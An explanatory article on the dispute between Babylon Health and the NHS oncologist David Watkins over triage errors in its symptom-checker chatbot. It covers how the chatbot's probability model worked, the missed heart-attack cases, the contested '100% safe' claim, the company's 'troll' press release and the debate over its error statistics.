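# The dispute between Babylon Health and David Watkins over chatbot triage errors

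## The chatbot, the anonymous doctor and the events of 2017 to 2020

Babylon Health was a London company that offered medical consultations by video and ran a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and told them where to seek help. From 2017 David Watkins, a consultant oncologist (a senior hospital cancer specialist) in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), argued in public that the chatbot missed emergencies such as heart attacks. He used the name "Dr Murphy" and the Twitter account @DrMurphy11 until February 2020, when he gave his real name at a public debate and Babylon called @DrMurphy11 a "troll" in a press release. The two sides disagreed about how often the chatbot went wrong and how much the errors mattered, and their dispute raised the question of who was responsible for finding out.

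Ali Parsa, a former Goldman Sachs banker who had already founded a hospital company, started Babylon in 2013. In 2017 it opened GP at Hand, an NHS general practice whose patients saw doctors by video through Babylon's app. The practice had more than 51,000 registered patients by 2019, according to *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (Powell, 2026). MedCity News reported that Babylon raised $550 million that year from investors led by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The chatbot was in the same app as the video consultations but was a separate service, so checking one did not cover the other. Babylon went bankrupt in 2023 and sold GP at Hand to the American company eMed.

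### How a symptom checker works

A symptom checker is software that asks a user about symptoms and returns possible causes and advice on what to do next. According to *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?*, users of Babylon's app pick a symptom from a standard list and answer further questions. The app then shows conditions that might be responsible and suggests a next step, such as care at home or a doctor's appointment. This last step is called triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and where. Triage can be right even when the list of causes is wrong, for example when the app misidentifies a condition but correctly sends the patient to hospital.

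Babylon's first version did only triage. In *Sorting out symptoms*, Middleton, Butt and colleagues (2016) explained that long lists of frightening diseases make users anxious, and that advice on where to go was more useful. The user chose a part of the body and answered multiple-choice questions, perhaps ten or twelve in a minute or two. Medical experts had arranged the questions in a series of decision trees, in which each answer determines the next question. Some answers led straight to an outcome. Written rules directed users to hospital care if they reported a red flag, which is a symptom or combination of symptoms that calls for urgent assessment because it may signal a dangerous condition. A seizure is a red flag, and so is chest pain together with shortness of breath. Other answers raised or lowered a running score of "clinical worry", which helped to choose between a GP, a pharmacy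 and care at home. If the program had collected several outcomes by the end, it displayed the most urgent. The weakness of this design is that it reliably catches an emergency only if somebody has written a rule for it.

Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, joined Babylon in late 2016, when his colleagues were starting to build a replacement for the system that would use probabilities. The existing system was "just decision trees within spreadsheets", he recalled in *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’*, a 2023 MedCity News article on the company's collapse.

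Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, set out how the replacement worked. It was a network with three layers: risk factors, diseases and symptoms. For each disease the program needed to know how common it was, which Babylon took from epidemiological data where it could, and how often it produced each symptom, which Babylon got by asking several medical experts for estimates. Bayes' rule combines the two:

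probability of the disease, given the symptoms ∝ how common the disease is × how likely it is to cause those symptoms

As a made-up example, suppose a mild disease affects 1 in 100 people like the user and gives 20% of them chest pain, while a dangerous one affects 1 in 1,000 and gives 90% of them chest pain. Multiplying the two figures for each disease gives 0.002 and 0.0009. If nothing else could explain the pain, the mild disease has a probability of about 69% and the dangerous one about 31%, even though chest pain is far more common among people with the dangerous one. The program then picked the follow-up questions that would best confirm or rule out the most likely conditions. It showed the user only conditions that passed a threshold combining probability with severity.

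Triage needed a further calculation. There were six possible recommendations: an ambulance, the emergency department (A&E), a GP within six hours, a GP within a week, a pharmacy, or self-care. For each one, the program multiplied the probability of every disease by the harm that the recommendation would do to somebody who had it, and added up the results. It then added a penalty that rose with urgency, to discourage needless trips to hospital:

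total cost of a recommendation = sum over diseases of (probability × harm) + penalty for urgency

The program chose the recommendation with the lowest total. If staying at home does 1 unit of harm to a patient with the mild disease and 100 units to a patient with the dangerous one, self-care scores about 32. If A&E does no harm in either case and carries a penalty of 5, the program should send the user to A&E while still listing the mild disease first. The program also had fixed red-flag rules, which set the urgency regardless of the probabilities.

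Under-triage, which is advice less urgent than the patient's condition requires, could therefore occur for several reasons. An expert might have underestimated how often a disease causes a symptom, or the program might not have asked the question that mattered. A red-flag rule might have been missing. The penalty might also have been set too high, which would leave more sick people at home, though lowering it would send more healthy people to A&E.

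Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, noted that as of June 2018 Babylon had not yet released the model they were testing. Watkins's recordings from 2017 and early 2018 therefore show an earlier system. In February 2020 he told MedCity News that some of the fundamental flaws from 2017 were "still evident today". If the new model had replaced the earlier system by then, those flaws had persisted in the new model.

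### The complaints, 2017 to 2019

Watkins first tried the chatbot at the start of 2017. He worked at the Royal Marsden, a specialist cancer hospital, and no one has pointed to any stake he held in a competitor. In Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*, he called himself "a jobbing doctor" with "no associations with health tech or AI". He typed in common complaints and red-flag symptoms, including chest pain and breathlessness, recorded the screen, and posted the recording if the advice looked wrong. He posted dozens of these recordings over three years.

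Watkins went to the authorities almost at once. Lomas (2021), in *UK's MHRA says it has 'concerns' about Babylon Health*, writes that he first reported his concerns in February 2017, to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health care providers in England, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. He first complained about the apparent lack of rigorous clinical testing. Watkins said he also alerted Babylon to problems with the algorithm at about this time, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as 'troll'* (2020). Powell dates the start of Watkins's criticism to 2018, which is a year too late.

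By May 2018 Watkins considered the situation critical. The chatbot was missing red flags, he told Pulse, and he asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators. Nobody acknowledged the request. That same month, Lomas reports, the MHRA independently raised two cases with Babylon, one involving missed symptoms of a heart attack and the other a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg). The regulator was already pursuing the kind of fault Watkins wanted to discuss, but confidentiality rules limited what it could tell him, so to outsiders it seemed to be doing little.

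That summer the *Health Service Journal*, a trade paper for NHS managers, reported that regulators were looking into the chatbot, and the *Financial Times* then reported complaints from several doctors. Medical Brief's *High-profile health app under scrutiny after 'serious failures' complaints* summarises the *Financial Times* story. One doctor, whom the newspaper did not name, had complained about the heart attack and the thrombosis. Margaret McCartney, a GP and writer, and Hugo Farne, a respiratory doctor, had separately objected to Babylon's advertising, and a rheumatologist complained about the patients Babylon referred. Watkins was the most persistent critic but not the only one. Babylon answered that it had dealt with the MHRA's questions and was under no formal investigation. It added that the complaints about chest pain and thrombosis came from someone with "potentially vested interests",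 which the doctor denied having.

In February 2019 Watkins again warned the MHRA of potential risks to patients. The agency replied in August, but he did not think it was making Babylon do enough. He had also concluded that the pseudonym made him less effective. "As an anonymous entity, your voice isn't as strong," he told Pulse. By the end of the year he had decided where he would reveal his identity.

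### The debate at the Royal Society of Medicine

A conference on AI and digital health took place at the Royal Society of Medicine in London on Monday 24 February 2020. The organisers promised to "cut through the hype around AI". MEDizzy's *Livestream* reproduces their list of speakers, which gives the names and posts of people from Google Health, University College London and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The last entry is "Dr Murphy (@DrMurphy11), NHS Consultant".

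Babylon's representatives spoke before Watkins, and their presentation included the "Twitter troll" claim, which he took as a sign that the company had expected him. He then identified himself and gave a talk called "Cowboys and Unicorns: why validation is more important than valuation". Investors call a young company worth more than a billion dollars a unicorn, and Babylon's 2019 fundraising had valued it at over two billion. In British slang, a cowboy is a tradesman who does shoddy work. The title refers to the difference between a company's valuation, which can rise a long way without any evidence about its product, and that evidence. Watkins told the audience that there were "still fundamental flaws" in the chatbot. He asked for less attention to "prancing unicorns" and more to data showing that such technologies are accurate and safe.

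Keith Grimes, a doctor and Babylon's director of clinical AI and innovation, replied to Watkins in the discussion that followed. Digital Health News reported him saying that he had seen "nothing but hard work and dedication" from Babylon's staff and that Watkins's findings were "old news", though he was "keen to hear criticism". Parts of the audience booed him. His remark about dedication did not address Watkins's complaint, which was that Babylon had not fixed the faults. Calling the findings "old news" answered that complaint only if Babylon had since fixed those faults, which anyone with the app and a list of the old cases could have checked.

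Watkins told Pulse that he felt he had held "constructive conversations" with Babylon's leadership at the conference and had expected "a more mature response" as a result. Instead, Babylon issued the press release that same Monday, publishing figures on his use of the app. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for ‘2,400 Twitter troll tests’* notes that the release referred to him only by his Twitter handle.

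Watkins named himself on stage on the Monday, and the BBC programme aired on the Tuesday. Several reports date the revelation a day late. Lovett, in *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic*, wrote that Watkins "went public on the BBC", and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11* also ties the revelation to the broadcast. Babylon's release fits the earlier date, as it was dated the Monday and addressed @DrMurphy11 with the words "now that you have stepped out from behind your computer".

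### *Newsnight*, 25 February 2020

*Newsnight*, the BBC's late-evening current affairs programme, opened its item with a film about Babylon. In the film, Watkins entered the case of a 67-year-old smoker with chest pain into the chatbot. It suggested two causes, neither of them a heart attack, and advised seeing a GP within six hours. Amitava Banerjee, a consultant cardiologist, confirmed that a heart attack was far more likely. Watkins said there was no evidence that the chatbot was as safe as a GP doing the same job, and that it might be much less safe.

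Emily Maitlis then questioned Grimes and Watkins together for about six minutes. She told Grimes that Harvey, by then a former employee, had said nobody had assessed how well the app worked. According to the Dutch site SmartHealth, Grimes replied that the NHS had tested it. Maitlis and Watkins both objected that those tests had covered the service and the app's design but not the AI. This was Watkins's strongest moment in the exchange, because Grimes had not addressed what the NHS had tested.

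Grimes also maintained that the chatbot was "giving out safe information to patients" so that they could seek help at the right time, according to MedCity News. Timing was a sensible thing to defend, because a symptom checker that mistakes a heart attack for a stomach complaint does little damage if it still sends the patient to hospital. But in the case viewers had just watched, the timing was the problem, because six hours is a long wait for a man who may be having a heart attack.

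The argument made little progress on two other points. When Maitlis observed that Parsa was not a doctor, Grimes said that more than 600 doctors worked for Babylon, which indicated the company's expertise but not how well its software performed. Babylon had also complained that Watkins refused to engage, but he said that he had contacted a member of its leadership about the chatbot in 2018.

Grimes accepted that Watkins's tests had found 20 cases in which Babylon could improve the service, a milder description than the company's press release the day before, which had called them "genuine errors in our AI". He kept calling Watkins by his Twitter name throughout the interview. Telecare Aware left readers to decide who had won, and SmartHealth thought viewers would be a little unsatisfied because nobody had explained what the 20 errors were or how they might have affected a patient. In December,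 the MHRA told Watkins, in a letter seen by The Independent, that it shared his concerns.

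## Watkins's case: missed emergencies and exaggerated claims

Watkins argued that dangerous errors in the chatbot were easy to find and that Babylon corrected them one at a time while similar ones remained. He thought the errors mattered more because Babylon had sold the product as "100% safe" and as good as a doctor. By his own count, he found flaws in its handling of heart symptoms at least 28 times. That count does not measure how often the chatbot failed ordinary users, because Watkins chose the cases and posted the ones that went wrong. But one recording is enough to show that a fault exists, and journalists who tried a similar case got a similar result.

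### Chest pain

In July 2018 the *Financial Times* tested the chatbot by entering the details of a 66-year-old obese male smoker with sudden chest pain and heavy sweating, according to Medical Brief. The chatbot answered that nine out of ten people with similar symptoms were probably having a panic attack, and it did not mention a heart attack. The NHS website's advice on chest pain was to call an ambulance if the pain began with symptoms such as sweating. Babylon replied that outcomes could vary "if a different symptom is selected", because each symptom changes the probability of many diseases. Any program of this kind works that way, so the safety of the advice depended on which symptom a user picked from a list.

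A hospital doctor described similar tests that October in the New Statesman's *Could an app replace your GP* (2018). The app seemed to struggle to tell a heart attack from a panic attack, and it suggested multiple sclerosis to a user with symptoms of a chest infection.

Babylon fixed individual cases. In 2018, Watkins complained to the trade site AI News that, among other errors, the chatbot had told an obese 48-year-old heavy smoker with chest pain to book a consultation. By February 2020, when AI News published *Babylon Health lashes out at doctor who raised AI chatbot safety concerns*, Babylon had corrected that error and Watkins had found others.

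One of these was the 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain shown on *Newsnight*. MedCity News reported that the chatbot gave him two possible causes, gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) and a sickle cell crisis (a painful complication of an inherited blood disorder). The chatbot left out the more likely cause. A sickle cell crisis was very unlikely because the disorder usually appears in early childhood, so a man of 67 would almost certainly already know he had it.

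Both of Babylon's designs help explain why fixing single cases might not have been enough. In a decision tree, a new rule for one combination of symptoms leaves every other combination unchanged. In the later probability network, changing one estimate alters the ranking of diseases in many cases at once, and some of those rankings may get worse. The errors of 2018 and 2020 involved patients of different ages with different symptoms, so they do not prove that any particular repair had failed, but they suggest that Babylon had not found a general way to make the program treat chest pain in an older smoker as an emergency.

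Some of Babylon's own medical staff had similar worries. *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised For Gender* (Sharkey) cites a December 2018 *Forbes* report that they had reviewed the chatbot's 100 most frequently suggested outcomes before its launch. They judged that around 10–15% either missed warning signs of a serious condition, such as cancer or sepsis, or were wrong. The company delayed the launch, though according to *Forbes* its doctors remained concerned. Babylon called the allegations "defamatory" and said that staff had a duty to report concerns formally.

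### The man and the woman

The comparison that caused Babylon the most trouble appeared in *The Times* in September 2019. It involved two invented patients, a man and a woman, both 60-year-old smokers with sudden chest pain and nausea. According to pharmaphorum's *NHS GP app under fire over Cummings links and chest pain diagnosis*, the chatbot told the man that he might be having a heart attack and should go to A&E. It told the woman that she was probably having a panic attack or pain from inflammation, and should contact her GP within six hours if the symptoms persisted. A woman whose pain eased for a while would not have been told to seek help.

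Only the patient's sex differed, which makes this test more informative than a single bad answer. The program evidently could recognise these symptoms as a possible heart attack, because it did so for the man.

Mobasher Butt, Babylon's chief medical officer, replied that the symptom checker told people the most likely causes of their symptoms, whereas a GP focused on ruling out the most serious ones. Babylon also said in a blog post, quoted by Sharkey, that the software was "not designed to highlight an unlikely and worst-case scenario". A contributor to the patient forum HealthUnlocked criticised the blog post in *Following from several other posts about gender bias, I offer this*, saying that it equated a 59-year-old woman's risk with a 44-year-old man's.

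Heart attacks are less common in women of about 60 than in men of the same age, so the program may have been right to give the woman a lower probability. Paul Leeson, a professor of cardiovascular medicine at Oxford, objected to its next step. He told *The Times* that, whether the patient was a man or a woman, "I would want to make sure I'm excluding heart attack first."

Babylon had promised "quick and effective improvements" if it found any bias in the research behind the checker. Watkins reported that the man and the woman were still getting different advice in November, two months after the story appeared.

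### The likeliest cause and the safest advice

Butt was right that the likeliest cause and the most serious one are different things, and a list of causes can reasonably put the likeliest first. Triage is a separate decision, because it must also weigh the harm of each mistake, as Babylon's newer model was designed to do. Suppose, as an invented example, that a missed heart attack is 100 times as costly as a needless trip to hospital. If p is the probability of a heart attack, then:

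expected cost of staying at home = 100 × p

expected cost of going to hospital = 1 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 1/101, or about 1%. Above that, the patient should go to hospital. If a patient has a 90% chance of a panic attack and a 3% chance of a heart attack, the expected loss is 3 for staying at home and 0.97 for going to hospital, so hospital is the better choice even though a panic attack is thirty times as likely.

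Suppose the man's probability of a heart attack is 10% and the woman's is 3%. Both figures could be correct, and the program could fairly show the two patients different lists of causes. But both patients should go to A&E, because both figures are above the 1% threshold. Different probabilities justify different advice only if the threshold falls between them. It would here if a missed heart attack were only 20 times as bad as a needless trip, because the threshold would then be 1/21, or nearly 5%.

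To defend its advice to the woman, Babylon therefore needed to say how likely a heart attack was in her case and how much weight it gave to missing one. Butt's reply included neither figure. The comparison with a man of 44 did not supply them either, because it supports the advice only if a 44-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea can safely wait six hours. Butt also said the checker gave information on whether the most serious potential cause of a symptom needed a visit to a hospital, GP or pharmacist. By that standard the advice to the woman was wrong, because the most serious potential cause of her pain was a heart attack.

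Butt's reply also fitted poorly with a 2016 paper he had written with Middleton and others. They explained that a practitioner doing triage looks first for red flags, and that finding one usually means sending the patient to A&E. They accepted that this would send some people to hospital needlessly. The percentages they published suggest that, in their own test, the program sent 24 invented patients to A&E, 7 of whom did not need to go.

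Babylon could have made the better argument that caution has drawbacks too. At a threshold of 1%, about 99 of every 100 people who only just reach it are not having a heart attack, and they all add to the queue in A&E. Middleton and colleagues criticised another symptom checker that told every user to seek emergency care, whatever their symptoms. A health service might reasonably choose a higher threshold, but it would have to defend that choice openly, and a threshold that kept this woman at home would be hard to defend.

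The probabilities themselves may also have been wrong. Sharkey cites British Heart Foundation research which found that women having a heart attack were 50% more likely than men to receive the wrong diagnosis. If doctors misdiagnose women's heart attacks, medical records undercount them, and a program that relies on those records will treat heart attacks in women as rarer than they are. The medical experts who supplied Babylon's estimates could have shared this bias. Outsiders could not check this without seeing the model's figures.

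### The breast lump and the blood clots

In February 2019 Watkins posted a video in which he entered the case of a 66-year-old woman whose only symptom was a new breast lump. The chatbot asked whether she was pregnant or breastfeeding, then suggested osteoporosis, a thinning of the bones, as a "moderately likely" cause. Powell (2026), in *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups*, describes the lump as painful, while Sharkey mentions only that it was new. The result is equally bad in both accounts, since NHS guidance was that a GP should check breast lumps.

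Osteoporosis does not cause breast lumps. Babylon's spokesperson nevertheless told the newspaper *i* that the statistics had correctly identified it as "the most likely medical issue to require attention". This makes sense only if the program was estimating which diseases a woman of 66 was likely to have, whether or not they explained the lump. If 20% of women her age have osteoporosis and 10% of new lumps at that age are cancer (again, invented figures), osteoporosis ranks above cancer, because the lump does not change the probability of osteoporosis. The arithmetic is correct, but the ranking does not tell the woman what is likely to have caused her lump.

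The spokesperson conceded that a user would be concerned about the lump even though the risk of cancer was low, and said Babylon was considering whether the checker "should address the presenting complaint first". But the low risk of cancer was not a good reason to put the lump second. GPs examine breast lumps knowing that most are harmless, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

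Watkins reported the same kind of failure with suspected blood clots in the leg or the lung. A clot that forms in a leg vein can break away and block an artery in the lungs, which can be fatal, yet the only early signs may be a swollen and painful calf. Most sore calves have a harmless cause, so a program that looks for the most likely explanation will tend to miss the clot. Babylon knew how serious the condition was, since Middleton and colleagues gave a clot in the lung as their example of an emergency among the cases they used to test the first version. Babylon's public reply to the thrombosis complaint in 2018 did not explain why the chatbot had missed the clot.

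### The "100% safe" claim

Watkins told Pulse that he could have accepted a chatbot that was "just flawed", but he objected that Babylon had called it "100% safe" and as good as a doctor. "You can't have it both ways," he said. Babylon had supported the second claim with a disputed comparison on questions for the GPs' professional exam. It stated in its disclaimers that the chatbot's answers were not diagnoses or medical advice, but claimed in its publicity that the advice was safer than a doctor's. Users who believed the publicity had less reason to get a second opinion after a reassuring answer, so the same error could do more harm.

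The figure of 100% came from the 2016 test. A medical expert at Babylon who had not helped develop the program wrote 102 vignettes, or invented patient cases, which independent experts reviewed. Actors played these patients in mock consultations with 12 doctors and 17 nurses, and also entered the cases into the app. All 102 of the app's outcomes then passed a safety review, compared with 98% of the doctors' and 97% of the nurses'. The gap between the app and the doctors was two cases, and Middleton and colleagues suspected that the actors might have strayed from their scripts in the consultations.

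The test was too small to support a claim of complete safety. Only 17 of the 102 patients needed emergency care, the cases where a mistake was most dangerous. A program that missed one emergency in ten would still get all 17 right about one time in six.

Babylon's website presented the result as a general fact about the app, saying that an "independent study" had found that it "gave safe advice 100% of the time" (Hammond, 2017, *Private Eye Medicine Balls 1455 October 6, 2017*). Margaret McCartney had pointed out in the *BMJ*, the British medical journal, that the study was not independent, since five of its six authors were current or former Babylon employees and the sixth was Parsa. She added that it was a simulation with actors and left out essential details of the cases. Another page on Babylon's website said, accurately, that the app had given safe advice in 100% of "the cases used in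 the test". But a single recording of dangerous advice was enough to refute the claim of "100% of the time", however many tests Watkins had run to get one.

Butt also claimed in the *BMJ* that the app had cut same-day GP consultations by 40% by giving people reliable information and advice. Hammond objected that Butt gave no references. Even if the figure was right, it could not show that the advice was reliable, because consultations also fall when a program wrongly tells sick people they do not need one.

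McCartney took the safety claim to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator. Earlier in 2017, after another of her complaints, the ASA had told Babylon to stop claiming the "world's best doctors" and the "world's most advanced AI". Babylon withdrew the "100%" claim after the ASA raised it, and by July 2018 the page she had complained about no longer existed in the same form. The ASA's website then listed five complaints about Babylon's advertising as informally resolved, which means the advertiser agrees to change its wording and the ASA publishes no ruling. The ASA's formal ruling of October 2018, *Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd*, dealt with advertisements promising an NHS GP "in minutes", not with the chatbot's safety.

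In February 2020, Watkins quoted Babylon's "100% safe" claim, which the company had dropped more than eighteen months earlier. He wanted to know why the authorities had let Babylon make such claims when doctors were already raising concerns.

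## Babylon's case, and the reaction to its press release

Babylon's best argument was that someone who looks for failures cannot show how often ordinary patients encounter them. Watkins chose his cases and posted the ones that worried him. Any GP would look dangerous if the public saw only the mistakes a critic had selected. Babylon also said in its press release of 24 February 2020 that a "panel of senior clinicians" had investigated every concern and that the company had fixed the genuine errors immediately, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. This was at least technically plausible, since Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, had said its staff could "look under the hood" and follow the program's reasoning, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019).

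Babylon then said that people had used its AI "millions of times" and that "not one single patient" had reported harm. It also said that the AI met regulatory standards in five countries and that 85% of users gave it five stars, according to Telecare Aware. Babylon told journalists that the NHS had validated the technology as safe. An anonymous hospital doctor had told the New Statesman in 2018 that the service was "absolutely woeful", but accepted that the risk was by then low because Babylon had begun to present it as a more basic triage app.

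The star ratings add little to this case, since users will probably like quick reassurance whether or not it is correct. The NHS validation would be stronger evidence if outsiders could read it. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, a university teaching case, describes an internal validation in which the program triaged patients appropriately every time, but adds that further details do not appear to be public.

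Babylon's release ended with a footnote saying that its AI tools provided "information only", did not diagnose and were no substitute for a doctor. That is a fair warning about the list of possible causes, but it does not answer a complaint about triage, because "see a GP within six hours" is not a diagnosis and a user may act on it. Babylon also stressed that people with more serious concerns should not use the chatbot, according to Prospect's *The inside story of Babylon Health* (2020). But many people consult a symptom checker because they do not know whether their symptoms are serious. Babylon had also made bolder claims about its product elsewhere. The London Review of Books' *Weighed in the Balances* recounts Parsa telling a 2018 conference that the company's AI was about to revolutionise healthcare.

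### What the figures count

Babylon said Watkins had spent "hundreds of hours" on 2,400 tests, had raised concerns about fewer than 100 of them, and had found 20 "genuine errors in our AI". Watkins told the technology site TechCrunch that this was "absolute nonsense". He thought he had done 800 or 900 full run-throughs and found a problem in about a third.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
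|---|---|---|
| 20 errors ÷ 2,400 tests | 0.8% | Errors Babylon accepted, as a share of all the tests it counted |
| 20 errors ÷ fewer than 100 complaints | More than 20% | Share of Watkins's complaints that Babylon accepted |
| One third of 800 to 900 run-throughs | Roughly 270 to 300 | Run-throughs in which Watkins saw a problem |

The two sides may have counted different things. Watkins counted full run-throughs, so Babylon's larger total could include sessions he abandoned partway. He also said that many of his runs were repeats, to confirm a fault, see whether Babylon had fixed it, or record it for Twitter. If he ran each faulty case about three times, fewer than 100 complaints could account for nearly 300 bad run-throughs. If that guess is right, much of the gap between 0.8% and a third comes from how each side counted.

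According to Becker's Hospital Review, Babylon said that almost all of the concerns were misrepresentations or mistakes by Watkins, but by its own figures (second row of the table), more than one in five was correct. Babylon also accused him of "over 6,000 misleading attacks", which is at least 60 for every test he had complained about. Watkins replied in Digital Health News that Babylon had never questioned the factual accuracy of any individual tweet.

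None of these percentages measures the error rate for ordinary users. Watkins concentrated on red flags and common complaints, so he probably found more dangerous errors than a random user would. But repeat tests increase the total, and a successful retest after a repair makes the program look better than it was when he found the fault. Babylon's figure also depends on what its panel counted as an error. Some of these biases raise the percentages and others lower them, and nobody can correct for them without the individual results. SmartHealth asked how 0.8% compared with the error rate of a human GP, but answering that would require giving GPs the same cases.

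Even an overall error rate from a fair sample could mislead. Suppose that 1 in 100 users has an emergency, and that the chatbot gives insufficiently urgent advice to one in five of those people and correct advice to everybody else. Its overall error rate is then 0.2%, a quarter of the figure Babylon published, but its error rate for people having an emergency is 20%. Neither side had the figure that mattered, which was how often the chatbot gave insufficiently urgent advice to people who needed urgent care.

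### Why no reports of harm is weak evidence

To report harm to Babylon, a patient had to survive, learn that the advice had been wrong, connect the outcome with the chatbot and decide to tell the company. Someone who had a heart attack after the chatbot suggested gastritis would go to hospital, where the staff might never hear about the app.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let r be the share of harmed users who tell Babylon. If the company should expect three reports on average, it still has about a 5% chance of receiving none. With no reports, therefore, the most harm that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is:

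number of people harmed ≈ 3 ÷ r

If every harmed user reports it, the upper limit on the number of people harmed is three. If only one in a thousand does, the limit is 3,000. More uses would lower the possible rate of harm, but not the possible number of people harmed. According to Undark, Babylon put its total at more than 1.7 million uses in December 2019, and 3,000 cases among those would be about one in 570. There is no evidence that the chatbot harmed anywhere near that many people, but a lack of patient reports cannot rule it out.

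Babylon was well placed to do better, because it ran a general practice, GP at Hand, as well as a chatbot. Powell cites a finding that 55% of the practice's users had used the symptom checker. With patients' consent, the company could have compared the chatbot's advice with what their doctors later found.

Butt told the New Statesman in 2018 that a randomised controlled trial would be too slow for "rapidly evolving technology", since the results would be out of date before they appeared. He said that Babylon instead had internal and external clinicians test the product continually, in a process he called "incredibly robust". His point about speed has some merit, but it applies equally to the millions of past uses, some of which involved earlier versions of the software.

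### Who refused to meet whom

Babylon said in the release that it had tried "at every stage" to start a positive conversation. It said it had invited Watkins to test its AI and meet the senior doctors who built its products, but that he "refused to meet us". In Pulse, Watkins pointed to his May 2018 request for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators, which had gone unacknowledged.

Each account has some support. Babylon says it invited Watkins to talk, and his Twitter thread records that it offered him a chat in 2017. But if he asked for a meeting a year later, Babylon's phrase "at every stage" is wrong. The two proposals also differed, because a private conversation with Babylon would have left out the regulators. Watkins, who was then anonymous, could hardly have visited the company's offices without revealing his identity.

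By the summer of 2018, Watkins had more reason to stay anonymous. In a news report that July, carried by MacSurfer, a Babylon spokesman said the anonymous person who had complained to the MHRA about missed heart attacks had "repeatedly tried to troll Babylon on Twitter". The spokesman said such behaviour broke the code of the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses and disciplines British doctors, and "would lead to punitive action". Babylon didn't name the person, but the description fits @DrMurphy11. The company was therefore using the word "troll" about a critic about 19 months before the press release.

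The complaint about the GMC's code had some basis, because the guidance said that doctors who identify themselves as doctors on public social media should also give their names. The GMC also expects doctors to speak up when they believe patients are at risk, and Watkins had taken his concerns to the regulators as well as to Twitter.

Babylon questioned the motives of other critics too. In 2018, besides its remark about "vested interests", it referred to people who "claim to be doctors". When a rheumatologist said that Babylon had wrongly referred three patients to him, the company put his job title in quotation marks and spoke of "blatant self-interest", according to Medical Brief. Some critics did have a financial interest. A GP practice receives a flat annual payment for each registered patient, which Powell put at about £180 in 2021, and loses it when the patient moves to GP at Hand. Hospital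 oncologists such as Watkins receive no such payment. A critic's motives also don't make a recording of the chatbot missing a heart attack any less informative.

Watkins told MedCity News in 2023 that a journalist had emailed him in the summer of 2018 to say that Butt claimed the videos had been edited to make the chatbot look bad. Babylon did not respond to MedCity News. If Butt did say this, Babylon's 2020 press release undercut his claim by accepting 20 of Watkins's findings as genuine.

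Contact resumed shortly before the debate, when a Babylon employee who was also a fellow of the Royal Society of Medicine approached Watkins. In its press release, Babylon then asked him to publish all his work and let "any objective expert" assess it, which it called "a big offer". Full publication was a sensible remedy for a selective sample, but Babylon already held much of the evidence because it had counted the tests and reviewed the complaints. Without waiting for Watkins, it could have described the 20 errors and explained why it rejected the other complaints. MedCity News reported that Babylon did not confirm which errors it had fixed.

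### How doctors and the press reacted

Hugh Harvey, the former Babylon employee, responded to the company's offer by tweeting "Irony is not dead". Other users explained the irony to Digital Health News's readers. Babylon was asking a doctor to publish his spare-time testing in full when it had published no randomised trial of the chatbot's safety in a peer-reviewed journal. The demand was reasonable, but Babylon had the greater duty to meet it because it sold the product.

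Christina Farr, a journalist at the American business channel CNBC, objected to the word "troll" because Watkins had found problems that Babylon then fixed, which made the technology safer. Another Twitter user, quoted by Lovett, said Watkins had done the company "a substantial service (for free)". The 20 errors make this hard to dispute. Babylon had presented the hundreds of hours he spent as a sign of obsession, but in that time he found faults that the company had missed in its own testing or left unfixed.

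Watkins was more worried about Babylon's staff. He told Pulse that he found the release "mildly threatening", and asked how employees could speak up if the company treated criticism this way. He told TechCrunch that Babylon's clinicians would "think twice about raising concerns". Former employees later wrote to him anonymously, though the press release alone does not prove that anyone kept quiet.

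The trade press was mostly unsympathetic to Babylon. SmartHealth called the release a PR blunder and remarked that first-year communication students learn not to attack the person. Digital Health News mentioned it alongside the company's threats to sue publications and its earlier legal action, later dropped, against the CQC over an unfavourable report. Powell, writing six years later, finds it telling that Babylon accused Watkins of trolling when he was pointing out the software's limits. She also has a reservation about the critics, who argued about how well the software worked but not about whether anyone should automate diagnosis.

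Lovett's article and the reports in Pulse and Digital Health News quote nobody outside Babylon in support of its press release. Matt Hancock, the health secretary and a user of Babylon's app, did support the company, and Telecare Aware noted his "visible advocacy of Babylon in the NHS". When the MP Sarah Wollaston asked him in July 2018 why no regulator was examining the safety of diagnostic apps, he said the answer to such challenges was to "keep improving the technology" and make sure the rules kept pace, a position compatible with welcoming someone who finds faults.

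Babylon was still contesting the criticism in July 2020, when Watkins told Prospect that his allegations were "not false". By March 2021, after the MHRA had written to Watkins to say it shared his concerns, the company was defending itself on other grounds. In *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*, Lintern (2021) quotes a spokesperson saying that the regulator had imposed no penalties and that Babylon was "going further than most other UK digital healthtech companies".

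### Publishing a user's activity

Margaret McCartney raised a separate objection, about "data and confidentiality of users". People tell a symptom checker things they might not tell their families. Babylon had looked up how one user had used the app and published the results to win an argument, so other users could reasonably wonder what it might do with their records.

Babylon told Lovett that it had released "non-personal statistical data" and had complied with its data protection obligations throughout. The company said the volume of use made it clear that the symptoms were theoretical and did not come from a worried patient. It added that it had published the figures to reassure users about accuracy and did not publish "genuine individualized user health data".

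The claim that the data were "non-personal" is hard to sustain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which still applied in Britain in February 2020, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and counts online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. Pseudonymous information remains personal data if somebody can link it to the individual using further information. Statistics normally fall outside the law because they combine many people's data and no longer identify any of them. Babylon's figures described one man's use of the app and were attached to a Twitter handle whose owner had given his name in public that same day, as Babylon acknowledged in the release.

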